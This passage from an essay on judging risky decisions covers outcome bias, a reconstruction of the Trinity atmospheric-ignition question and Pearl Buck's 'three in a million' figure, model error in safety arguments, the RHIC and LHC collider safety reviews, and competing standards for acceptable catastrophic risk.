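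Medical teachers make a similar mistake about trainees. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, had 62 supervisors mark trainee doctors who had failed to consider a second plausible diagnosis. In one case, the trainee treated breathlessness as pneumonia without testing for a blood clot in the lung. The average mark across six such cases was 6.26 out of 10 if the patient recovered and 5.25 if the missed diagnosis did harm. The pass mark in the Netherlands is 6, so the same error earned a passing mark on average only when the trainee was lucky.

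Later research on how people respond to near misses is more mixed. Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, reports four studies that support one explanation of the riskier choices: people attend to the details of the case at hand and neglect how often such cases end badly. Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019), in *Near-losses in insurance markets*, found that narrowly avoided losses changed how people traded insurance when they had to guess what others would do, but not how they valued it individually. Outside the laboratory, Dillon, in *Close encounters*, describes a study of two hurricanes in 1996. Bertha missed South Carolina after a warning, and the researchers found no sign that this false alarm made residents less willing to leave when Fran approached.

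Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, offer a reason why people respond differently to near misses. Using scenarios about hurricanes, cruises and oil drilling, they found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

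### Working rules

A judge can start by writing two verdicts on the decision, one for each way it could have ended, before looking at the outcome. If the gamble is famous, the judge already knows the outcome, but can still write the verdict they would have given on the same evidence if the gamble had failed, and compare it with the verdict on the success. Nothing the decider knew can explain a difference between the two verdicts, because the evidence is the same in both cases. The verdicts may still differ on what the decider has to answer for, as Nagel's do.

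The evidence for this rule is indirect. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* notes that outcome bias is smaller when the same person rates both outcomes, and Baron and Hershey's students often repeated their first answer. But the bias did not disappear in their experiment, and *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context* reports a very large effect (*d* = 1.69) among 46 people who each rated decisions with both kinds of outcome. The judge therefore has to compare the two ratings explicitly and explain any gap. Reflecting afterwards is no substitute. The Dutch supervisors' scores did not change when they marked the cases again after writing detailed feedback, nearly all of it about the trainee's reasoning.

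An even better method is to have people who do not know the result read the file. Plaum and colleagues supply the best evidence for this. Physicians in their study who heard no outcome approved the abdominal care about as often as those who heard good news, and approved the poor chest pain care about as rarely as those who heard bad news. Scientific journals use a version of this method when they review a study's design before its results exist. Aiyer and colleagues point to this practice and describe an experiment in which reviewers recommended a forged manuscript with positive results more often than an otherwise identical one without them.

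It is harder to hide the outcome from reviewers when the outcome is that the world still exists. Someone could disguise the names and dates and present the gamble as a proposal awaiting approval, or mix its file with those of gambles that failed. Someone also needs to check the file for missing warnings, because an archivist who knows that nothing went wrong may have left them out.

Near misses should be graded as partial failures. The grade depends on whether the safeguards worked as the deciders had planned, not on whether disaster followed. If a valve stuck and a change in the wind prevented the explosion, the plan still failed at the valve. The decision to rely on that valve may have been reasonable given the evidence at the time, and should be judged separately. A false alarm that nearly started a nuclear war should be treated the same way.

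Tinsley and colleagues' result supports this rule most directly, because grading an event as a partial failure records it as a disaster that almost happened. NASA's experience also supports it. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, foam had struck the shuttle on at least seven launches before the *Columbia* disaster of 2003, and *Columbia* flew when the agency was reporting few near misses. The researcher Peter Madsen found that NASA catalogued near misses better, and used them to improve its operations, when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. That is a correlation in one agency's records, and leaders who stress safety probably change other things as well.

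## Reconstructing what was known: the first atomic test

To judge an old gamble on what was known at the time, reviewers first have to find out when people made each choice, what else they could have done, how large they thought the risk was, what they doubted and whom they told. The first atomic test, code-named Trinity, is a good case to practise on. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the bomb, carried it out in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. Three years earlier, some of its physicists had asked whether such an explosion could set fire to the air. There were two choices, three years apart, that rested on very different evidence. The popular story that the physicists never found out and went ahead anyway merges the two.

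### From the question to the test

In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley to study whether a fission bomb, which gets its energy from splitting heavy nuclei, was feasible. *The Berkeley summer study* (Seidel, 1992) dates the meeting to June, while HistoryNet dates its start to the second week of July. The group soon decided that it was feasible and moved on to a larger bomb. Edward Teller wanted to use the heat of a fission bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen whose nuclei release energy when they fuse. Teller asked what a bomb that could ignite deuterium would do to the nitrogen in the air.

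In a 1991 interview published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at the Los Alamos laboratory, described what happened next. Oppenheimer called it "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe worked out whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "incredibly unlikely". He thought this convinced Teller very quickly, and Oppenheimer too once he was back. A scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory told a version in which Bethe returned after an hour and said "rubbish".

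The accounts disagree about when Oppenheimer made his trip. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) write in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that he travelled from Berkeley in the summer of 1942 to see Compton, who drove him to a lake house in Michigan. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the trip to July 1943 and gives Los Alamos as the starting point. If he went in 1942, the alarm probably lasted days or weeks, whereas a 1943 trip would mean that the director of the bomb laboratory was still alarmed a year after Bethe had answered the question. Bethe's account supports 1942, because he remembered doing his calculation around the time Oppenheimer was away.

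According to Wiescher and Langanke, Compton later recalled agreeing with Oppenheimer that more experiments were needed to confirm that the air would not burn. Before the test, nobody measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, but the physicists improved their calculations. After Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943, Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski there. Bethe considered Konopinski's calculations much better than his own. In Time's *The Work of Many Men*, Teller credits Konopinski with proving that even a fusion bomb could not ignite the atmosphere or the ocean.

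People were still joking about the danger just before the test. Bethe remembered Enrico Fermi taking bets on whether the air would catch fire, to relieve the tension, and Time reports that one scientist offered an "uncollectible" bet at ten to one. The odds reveal little about what anyone believed, since nobody could collect after an ignition. James Conant, a chemist and one of the project's senior administrators, provides better evidence of lingering unease. The flash was so much longer and brighter than he had expected that, for an instant, he thought the atmosphere had ignited. His fright shows that he knew of the concern, but it isn't evidence that anyone had found a mistake in the work addressing it. Seidel concludes that the test ended the worry.

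### Why the air did not burn

Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse in large numbers only if the air is hot enough for them to collide at very high speed. When two fuse, they can form a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), releasing up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). For the reaction to spread, this energy has to heat the surrounding air until its nuclei fuse as well.

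Most of the energy escapes before it can heat the next layer of air. The hot nuclei pass some of it to electrons, and the electrons give it off as X-rays when they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry the energy away.

The physicists summarised the balance in a "safety factor", the rate at which hot air loses energy divided by the rate at which fusion produces it. If a patch of air loses 600 units of energy a second and fusion supplies 10, the safety factor is 60 and the reaction dies out. The reaction can sustain itself only if the factor is below 1.

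In 1947, David Hawkins, the project's official historian, reported a factor of exactly 60. It applied at a temperature of 3 MeV, or about 35 billion degrees (physicists often express temperatures as energies). That is roughly 100 times the temperature the physicists thought would ignite deuterium, and an even larger multiple of the temperature of a fission bomb.

The fullest surviving calculation is a Los Alamos report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. Where they were unsure, they chose the assumption that made ignition easier. For example, they assumed that every reaction released the full 17.7 MeV, and that nuclei fused as readily as their size would allow. Even then, the safety factor never fell below about 1.6. It was this low only at temperatures near 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees, whereas a bomb heats the air to a few million.

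A bomb would also have to heat a great deal of air. Alpha particles from the reaction travel about 57 metres, so many of them would escape a smaller fireball with their energy. Heating a ball of air of that radius to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of uranium or plutonium, even if all the energy went into the air. Trinity's yield corresponds to the fission of little more than one kilogram.

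Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They left open the distant possibility of "some other less simple mode of burning", and recommended further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

### What the physicists had before the test

The report dates from August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, so nobody could have relied on it when deciding to go ahead with the test. This is easy to miss in accounts like the one in Nautilus, which describes the report in the middle of its wartime story without giving the date.

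There is still good evidence that the physicists had done serious calculations by July 1945. Bethe and Teller both said that Konopinski did his work during the war, and Bethe insisted that the answer was "absolutely clear" before the test. Hawkins wrote that the question received the most careful attention early in the project. There is also a surviving reference to an unpublished 1943 report on the subject by Konopinski and Teller, which anyone reconstructing the decision would want to read.

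The evidence for what those calculations contained is weaker, because Bethe spoke 46 years after the test, and Hawkins wrote after the 1946 report and may have taken his figures from it.

Teller's letter to Fermi of 31 October 1945 is more useful because he wrote it after the test but before the report. Teller wrote that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a fusion bomb igniting the atmosphere. He thought the risk had been greater at the first test, when their conclusions had depended on "longer extrapolations from known facts". The physicists had therefore reached conclusions before Trinity, but on less secure grounds than they had a few months later. But Teller wanted to build the fusion bomb, and may have exaggerated the earlier uncertainty to make the new weapon look safe by comparison.

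Wiescher and Langanke argue that nobody could call ignition impossible without data on how often nitrogen nuclei fuse. But if Hawkins is right that the wartime calculations already used the highest fusion rates theory allowed, measurements would have been expected only to widen the margin of safety. They did so in the early 1950s, when physicists at Oak Ridge found that nitrogen fused less readily than the 1946 report had assumed. The more serious doubt in 1945 was whether the theory had left something out, such as a way of burning that nobody had thought of, and measuring nitrogen fusion would not have removed that doubt.

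It is also unclear whether the project could realistically have made the measurements. It did measure other fusion reactions during the war. *Introduction to Special Issue on the Early History of Nuclear Fusion* (Chadwick and Reed, 2024) quotes a July 1942 letter in which Oppenheimer asked for experiments on tritium, another heavy form of hydrogen. Physicists at Purdue carried out the first of these in 1943. The later nitrogen measurements needed a purpose-built accelerator, so waiting for them might have delayed the test by years.

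Secrecy limited who could check the work. Oppenheimer wanted the tritium experiments to be "secret squared", with as few people as possible aware of the project's interest in them. According to Bethe, even Compton, whom Oppenheimer had alerted, never saw Bethe's or Konopinski's calculations. If so, Compton had to take other people's word for the answer. None of the accounts of 1942 describes anyone taking the question to President Roosevelt.

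Hitler, by contrast, did hear about a similar danger. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, had asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue out of control, and Heisenberg gave no final answer. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Speer's recollection that the prospect did not please Hitler, but it attributes the decline of the German project mainly to logistics. Showing that a leader knew of a risk therefore doesn't show that the risk affected the decision.

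### Where "three in a million" comes from

Many retellings say that Compton set a limit on the acceptable risk. The source is a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, published after she had a conversation with Compton. According to the passage that Inside Science quotes, Compton would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than "approximately three in one million". Buck added that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

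There are several reasons not to rely on Buck's account. She wrote it fourteen years after the test and had no scientific training. Nautilus notes that many of her quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and questions how much of the interview took place. Bethe said she had completely misunderstood Compton.

The number also doesn't resemble anything in the known calculations, which compare energy lost with energy produced and don't give a probability. A safety factor of 60 does not mean a one-in-60 chance of disaster. To get from the factor to a probability, someone would have to estimate how likely the calculation was to be wrong by that much, and there is no sign that anybody at Los Alamos did this.

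Both the number and its meaning have changed in the retelling. Horgan gives the odds as slightly less than one in three million, about a ninth of Buck's figure. Some retellings give three in ten million, a tenth of her figure. In Buck's article, three in a million was the highest probability of ignition that Compton would accept. Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics who revived the story in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975, treated "slightly less" than that as the probability of ignition itself.

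Bethe replied to Dudley that there had never been any such probability, because "ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". The director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory told the government much the same in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975).

Bethe had been more cautious soon after the war. Time reported that he told a Senate committee it seemed "extremely unlikely" that atomic bombs could ignite the air or sea. He may have been allowing for much larger bombs in future, so this doesn't show that he had doubts about Trinity. But by 1982 he said that "from the first minute" he had not believed in the danger. Hindsight bias may have affected his memory, so his earlier statements deserve more weight than his later ones, and a note from 1942 would deserve more than either.

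A reconstruction should include Buck's figure as a claim made in 1959 about what Compton had said, not as an estimate that anyone had in 1942 or 1945.

### A fixed fact that nobody yet knew

Bethe's remark that ignition is not a matter of probabilities is right in one sense. The revolver's one-in-six risk describes how the gun behaves over many spins, which philosophers call an objective chance. Ignition carried no such risk, because every world with our physics would have survived the Trinity test.

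But a person can be unsure about something that is already settled. Someone halfway through checking a long sum may be 90 percent confident in the total, although it is already either right or wrong. Similarly, before Bethe did his calculation, a physicist at Berkeley could reasonably have assigned some probability to ignition. That probability would have described the physicist's uncertainty about nature, and it could fall as the calculations improved without any change in nature.

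The scientists needed an *ex ante* justification for the test even though the physics meant that everyone would survive, and that justification depended on what they had found out beforehand. Suppose Oppenheimer had somehow had a finished bomb in 1942 and had exploded it on the afternoon Teller asked his question. Everyone would have survived, for the same physical reasons as in 1945, but exploding it would still have been appalling because nobody had yet checked whether it was safe.

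### The choice in 1942 and the choice in 1945

With the evidence sorted by date, the file has two entries that need separate verdicts.

| | Summer 1942 | July 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Continue research on the bomb | Explode the first bomb |
| Alternatives | Stop, or pause until the calculations were done | Cancel, or wait for measurements or an outside review |
| View of ignition | An open question, then "incredibly unlikely" | Impossible, by Bethe's later account |
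| Main doubt | Only a quick calculation | Something missing from the theory |
| Who knew | The Berkeley group and Compton | People at the test site, including Conant |
| Chance to turn back | About three years | None after detonation |

In 1942, the physicists knew much less, but continuing the research could not ignite anything. Chadwick and Reed report that in February of that year the physicist Ernest Lawrence was pleased to have three samples of partly enriched uranium, each weighing 75 millionths of a gram. The first controlled chain reaction was still months away. Even someone who thought ignition quite likely could have defended continuing, as long as the group investigated the danger and was prepared to stop if it proved real. Stopping at once would have guarded against a danger that was years away, while the project's leaders feared that Germany might build the bomb first.

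The main argument against continuing is that large projects are hard to stop. By 1945, the government had built factories to make the material for the bomb, and Hawkins wrote that once the material was ready, every month of delay would count as a loss to the war. Anyone who chose to continue in 1942 made a test more likely and should have taken some responsibility for that. Still, continuing was reasonable on the evidence, and it would have been even if later calculations had shown that the air would burn, because the fault would then have been in carrying out the test.

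In 1945, the evidence was far stronger, but it also had to meet a much higher standard, because the test put everyone on Earth at risk and nobody could undo it. Germany had surrendered in May, so fear of a German bomb was no longer a reason to hurry, although the war with Japan continued.

A second check lowers the estimated risk much more if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose a physicist initially puts the probability that the bomb could ignite the air at 10 percent. A careful calculation would miss a real danger one time in 100 and would never raise a false alarm. If it finds no danger, the probability falls to about one in 900. If a second, equally reliable calculation with independent errors also finds no danger, the probability falls to about one in 90,000. Bethe's and Konopinski's calculations were not that independent. The two men worked in the same small circle, used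 the same nuclear theory and had no measurements of nitrogen fusion, so both calculations could easily have contained the same mistake.

On the other hand, Hawkins reported enormous safety margins, based on assumptions that favoured ignition. If the wartime calculations were anything like his description, the physicists had good reason to be confident that the test would not ignite the atmosphere. They were also right about why the air would not burn, so they did not survive a bad calculation by luck. They can be criticised for having the work reviewed too narrowly. Compton apparently never saw the working, and there is little sign that anyone outside the project checked it. This verdict covers only the danger of ignition, not whether they should have built the bomb or used it on cities.

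In 2026, Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on a petition about the pace of AI development that the Manhattan Project thought it might ignite the atmosphere but tested anyway. The comment combines the fear of 1942 with the decision of 1945, when the physicists had much better reasons to think the test was safe.

Later tests needed separate assessments. Bombs became far more powerful, physicists badly underestimated the yield of the 1954 Castle Bravo test, and underwater explosions raised the question of whether the sea might burn. Before the first underwater test, in 1946, Percy Bridgman, a specialist in high-pressure physics, wrote to Bethe about that danger. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he found any argument for "running even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" exceedingly weak.

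## Deciding whether the odds were acceptable

Suppose Pearl Buck's figure of three in a million had been a real estimate of the chance that the Trinity test would ignite the atmosphere. Would those odds have been acceptable? The usual starting point is the expected loss, which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by its size. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so the expected loss would have been about 7,000 deaths. If the test were run on a million Earths, about three would burn and the deaths would average about 7,000 per Earth, but on any one Earth either everyone or no one would die.

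Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, defends using this average. He assumes, as is common in risk analysis, that losing many lives is at least as bad as losing one life multiplied by their number, and that a cautious person never prefers a gamble to getting its average result for certain. It follows that a three-in-a-million risk to everybody is at least as bad as the certain death of 7,000 people. Anyone who would have refused to hold the test if it were certain to kill 7,000 people should therefore have refused it at these odds. Some leaders would probably have accepted that many deaths in a war that had already killed tens of millions.

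Counting future generations makes the expected loss much larger. Kent supposes that ten billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, each for a hundred years, which makes 10<sup>17</sup> lives. At odds of three in a million, the expected loss is 300 billion lives. Almost nothing a weapons test could do for the people of 1945 would outweigh that. Kent gives future lives full weight but knows that others do not. To distinguish the two views, he asks whether it would be far worse if everybody died than if almost everybody did, on a planet that stayed habitable. Someone who answers no has little reason to include the 300 billion.

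### When refusing is also dangerous

A gamble can be acceptable despite its expected loss, because refusing it may be more dangerous. Suppose humanity faces a 2 percent chance of extinction if it refuses the gamble and a 1 percent chance if it accepts. With eight billion people alive, refusing means 160 million expected deaths and accepting means 80 million. Refusing would be the reckless choice, and counting future generations would widen the gap.

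Anyone who uses this defence has to show, among other things, that the 1 percent is the total risk remaining after the gamble, including whatever is left of the old danger. If the gamble carries a 1 percent risk of its own and removes only a quarter of the original 2 percent, the total rises to about 2.5 percent. It would have to remove about half of the old danger to break even. Even if Toby Ord is right that humanity faces a one-in-six risk over the coming century, a gamble with the revolver's one-in-six odds would have to remove all of that danger to break even.

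The two figures also have to cover the same period. If the 2 percent danger is spread evenly over a century, waiting a year carries a risk of only about 0.02 percent, and a year of checking might well reduce the gamble's risk by more than that. So the defender has to compare the gamble with the best available alternative, not just with refusing forever. That alternative may be a delay or a safer version of the same project.

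Finally, the evidence for both figures must predate the choice and have faced the same scrutiny. People who want to go ahead have a motive to exaggerate the danger of holding back. When the figures are as close as 1 and 2 percent, a modest exaggeration is enough to reverse the answer.

Some of the people who set policy for particle colliders considered an argument that looks similar but is much weaker. According to Kent, under this "asteroid test" an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from large asteroids, which he puts at about one in a billion a year. Kent replies that an industry killing 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that many more die naturally. A collider does nothing to stop asteroids, so its risk is added to theirs, whereas the gamble in the earlier example was defensible because it reduced a danger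 that refusing would have left in place.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

These comparisons assume that the stated odds are right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Model error is the chance that the calculation behind a risk estimate is itself wrong. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

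P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

The overall risk is the chance that the argument is sound times the risk if it is sound, plus the chance that it is flawed times the risk if it is flawed.

A report might put the risk of disaster from an experiment at one in a billion, while a reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 percent chance of disaster if it is. The possibility of a flaw adds 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, so the reader should put the overall risk at about one in 100,000. This is ten thousand times the reported figure. If the disaster would kill all 8 billion people, the expected deaths rise from 8 to about 80,000.

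Even if the report had given a figure of one in a trillion, the overall risk would still be about one in 100,000. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in which the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10<sup>−40</sup> that black holes made in a collider would cause a disaster. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the reasoning is far larger than that, whatever the merits of the physics.

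To gauge how often careful arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals get. This is a rough guide, since physics may be more reliable than medicine, and many serious errors never lead to a retraction. They also distinguish three ways an argument can fail. The calculation can contain a mistake, as when engineers lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because two pieces of software used different units. The model can leave out something important even when the scientists understand the underlying theory. Or the theory itself can be inadequate. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, which is too low by a factor of more than 100, before anyone knew about radioactive heating.

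In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1 March 1954, the model used to predict the bomb's yield was wrong. The designers at Los Alamos predicted 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. They had neglected the contribution of lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The designers were experts working on a dangerous experiment in a mature science, at the same laboratory that had studied whether a bomb could ignite the air.

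But their prediction was wrong by a factor of between two and four. A mistake of that size would not have undermined the case for Trinity, where the margins were far wider. Castle Bravo is evidence that experts overlook things, but it is weaker evidence that their oversights are large enough to end the world.

Ord and colleagues answer several objections. One is that an error could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than stated. That is true of a moderate estimate, but if the stated risk is one in a billion, correcting an error could raise it by far more than it could lower it. Another objection is that no experiment could ever pass, because the chance of error never falls to zero. But a second, independent argument can reduce the risk. If that argument had its own one in 1,000 chance of an unrelated flaw, it would cut the overall risk in the example to roughly one in 90 million.

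A further objection is that nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for it to do so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal, so the two risks cancel out.

The pencil example also shows that the hardest number in the formula to defend is the risk of disaster if the argument is flawed. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and many flaws would make no difference to the danger. This risk is roughly what a sensible person would have assigned if nobody had written the report. For a pencil, that risk is close to zero. The risk is harder to dismiss when physicists have described a mechanism for the disaster and the report is the main reason to think it won't happen.

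### The collider reviews

Physicists faced this problem at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York that smashes gold nuclei together. The main worry was strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing many strange quarks, which are heavier relatives of the quarks in ordinary nuclei. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might attract nuclei, convert them and keep growing until it consumed the Earth.

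An earlier review had set a modest standard. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (Kapusta, 2008) describes a committee that met at Berkeley in January 1978 to consider whether another accelerator could make a similar kind of runaway matter. After a day and a half, its members agreed unanimously that the accelerator could not. Their conclusions filled one page. Decades later, Kapusta asked the laboratory director's office for a copy, but the office could not find one.

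In 1999, after letters and newspaper articles raised the alarm about RHIC, Brookhaven's director asked four physicists for a report. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues gave two kinds of argument. The theoretical one was that a disaster required several conditions, each unlikely. Strange matter would have to be stable, and the collisions would have to produce small strangelets that were negatively charged and lasted long enough. One model put the chance of RHIC ever making a suitable strangelet at about 2 × 10<sup>−35</sup>.

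The other, empirical argument was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) pointed out that a strangelet made on the Moon by a cosmic ray might be moving so fast that it would break up before it could do any harm, whereas one made at RHIC might be nearly at rest. They looked instead at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. If these collisions produced slow strangelets, the strangelets would end up inside new stars and destroy them, and astronomers would see far more supernovae than they do.

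Both groups' observations gave only upper bounds on the risk, and these depended on assumptions about how strangelets form. The table shows several bounds for RHIC's planned ten years of operation, with the expected deaths that each would allow among the six billion people then alive.

| Evidence | Collisions assumed to make strangelets | Risk is below | Expected deaths below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | Iron, at the energy of an older accelerator | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
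| Moon | Iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Moon | Gold, at RHIC's energy | No useful bound | No useful bound |
| Supernovae | Gold, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 50 million | 120 |

Dar and colleagues concluded from the supernova bound that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Kent replied that the bound was consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth within that time. He also thought it obvious that no government would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, so the bound alone was not reassuring enough. The first version of the Brookhaven review was worse, since it claimed that bounds as weak as one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error".

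The physicist Álvaro De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Jaffe and colleagues withdrew the reassuring language after Kent's criticism and said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. They relied on the theoretical arguments, which they considered sufficient without evidence from the Moon. Kent accepts that this may be defensible, but objects that it was not the argument originally given to the public. He understood that the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the first version.

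Kapusta adds that the bound mostly concerns whether the laws of nature permit dangerous strangelets at all. RHIC could therefore run for ever without harming anyone, whereas somebody eventually wins a lottery. This point corrects a common misreading but does not answer Kent, because people had to decide before anyone knew whether such strangelets were possible, as they did when the question was whether the air would ignite.

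Kent chose to examine only the empirical bounds, and he stressed that the true risk was exactly zero if current theory was correct. A fair assessment of RHIC has to combine both kinds of argument, using the formula for model error. Suppose the theoretical argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, and the supernova bound still limits the risk to one in 50 million if it is. The expected number of deaths is then at most about 0.01, which looks very safe.

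But the supernova argument can fail too. Jaffe and colleagues mention that it would not apply to strangelets that decayed in space before reaching a star but lasted long enough to be dangerous on Earth. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3 percent chance of error overall. Assuming a 1 percent risk of disaster in the event that both arguments failed, the expected deaths would come to about 18. Kent warns that the two arguments also share some physics, so a single mistake could undermine both. The case for running RHIC was good, but it depended on judgements about the reliability of physics that nobody had quantified.

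Theoretical arguments sometimes fail. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that Frank Wilczek, one of the four Brookhaven reviewers, had dismissed the possibility that colliders could make black holes, relying on assumptions that later work in string theory undermined. By the time CERN was completing the more powerful Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, its reviewers had to consider what would happen if black holes did appear.

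Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, considered three possibilities for any microscopic black holes the collider might make. Black holes that small should evaporate almost immediately. If they did not, charged ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, with no visible effect. If they were somehow neutral as well as stable, either they would grow too slowly to matter or ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The review concluded that there was no basis for any concern.

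Ord and colleagues praised this layered approach because each argument covers some of the cases in which the one before it fails, but they did not think the safety report should settle the matter. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and the whole argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of disaster given a flaw would have to be below about 0.15 percent. They thought so low a figure would need its own argument. The layers supply part of that argument, since several different lines of evidence would all have to fail to rule out a stable, neutral and fast-growing black hole. But neither side had a calculation that could establish the figure.

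### Three standards for the same gamble

Even people who agree on the probabilities can disagree about how much risk to accept. One approach is to set a fixed limit in advance. Kent starts from British rules for nuclear waste, which require operators to keep reducing the risk to the most exposed people until it is below one in a million a year. The accidents these rules cover would typically kill fewer than ten people. Kent reasons that a consistent policy would require the risk of an accident that killed everybody to be well below 10<sup>−15</sup> a year, and below 10<sup>−22</sup> if future lives count.

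De Rújula's objection to multiplying by the population has some merit. If the rule exists to protect each individual, the supernova bound satisfies it easily, because it limits each person's annual risk to one in 500 million. Kent's stricter limit follows only if it matters how many people would die together. It surely matters, since otherwise a risk of killing everyone would be no worse than the same risk of killing one person.

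Judging a gamble by its expected value allows any risk if the benefit is large enough. Many philosophers think this leaves too little room for caution. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, describes a birdwatcher who can visit a reserve where she will certainly see 49 new species, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. If every new species gives her equal pleasure, the risky reserve has the higher expected value, at 50. Yet it seems perfectly sensible for her to choose the certain 49.

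Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory permits this choice. In a gamble with two outcomes, expected value weights the better outcome by its probability, *p*. Buchak's theory replaces *p* with a number that depends on the person's attitude to risk, and gives the rest of the weight to the worse outcome. Pettigrew uses *p*<sup>1.5</sup> to represent moderate caution. If the better outcome has a probability of 0.5, someone with this attitude would give it a weight of only 0.35.

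Suppose an experiment has a one in 100,000 risk of killing eight billion people, and refusing it carries no comparable danger. Its expected loss is 80,000 lives. The moderately cautious person gives the disaster one and a half times its ordinary weight, so they count the loss as 120,000 lives. The table applies the standards to this experiment, with two possible benefits, and to the earlier gamble that reduces the total risk of extinction from 2 percent to 1 percent, counting only people now alive.

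| Standard | Saves 100,000 lives | Saves 10 million lives | Cuts total risk from 2% to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Moderate risk aversion | Refuse | Accept | Accept |
| Kent's limit | Refuse | Refuse | Neither option passes |

Expected value and risk aversion lead to the same choice in the last gamble, however cautious the person is, provided that only the probabilities of the outcomes change. A fixed limit on risk gives no guidance in that case unless it is combined with a rule for choosing between two unacceptable risks. A limit that applied only to what people do, and not to what they allow, would forbid the safer option. Adding Kent's 10<sup>17</sup> future lives changes the results in the other two columns, because the expected loss becomes a trillion lives and every standard rules out the gamble.

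Kent admits that strict limits can be too strict. A collider might contribute to an unforeseen discovery that saves many lives, and even a small chance of that could outweigh a tiny risk. Moderate risk aversion changes the weight given to such a benefit more than the weight given to the disaster. It gives a one in 100,000 chance of the best outcome a weight of about three in 100 million, roughly 300 times less than its probability. Someone who defends a gamble by its slight chance of an enormous benefit therefore has to judge it by expected value, or something close to it.

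Precautionary rules face the opposite worry, that they would prohibit almost anything if someone described a terrible enough outcome. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers this objection while defending the principle that a bigger possible disaster needs a lower probability to count. It replies that the objection is not relevant to AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. For tiny probabilities, a precautionary rule needs a requirement like the one Ord and colleagues use for the pencil, that there be a plausible mechanism that makes acting more dangerous than not acting.

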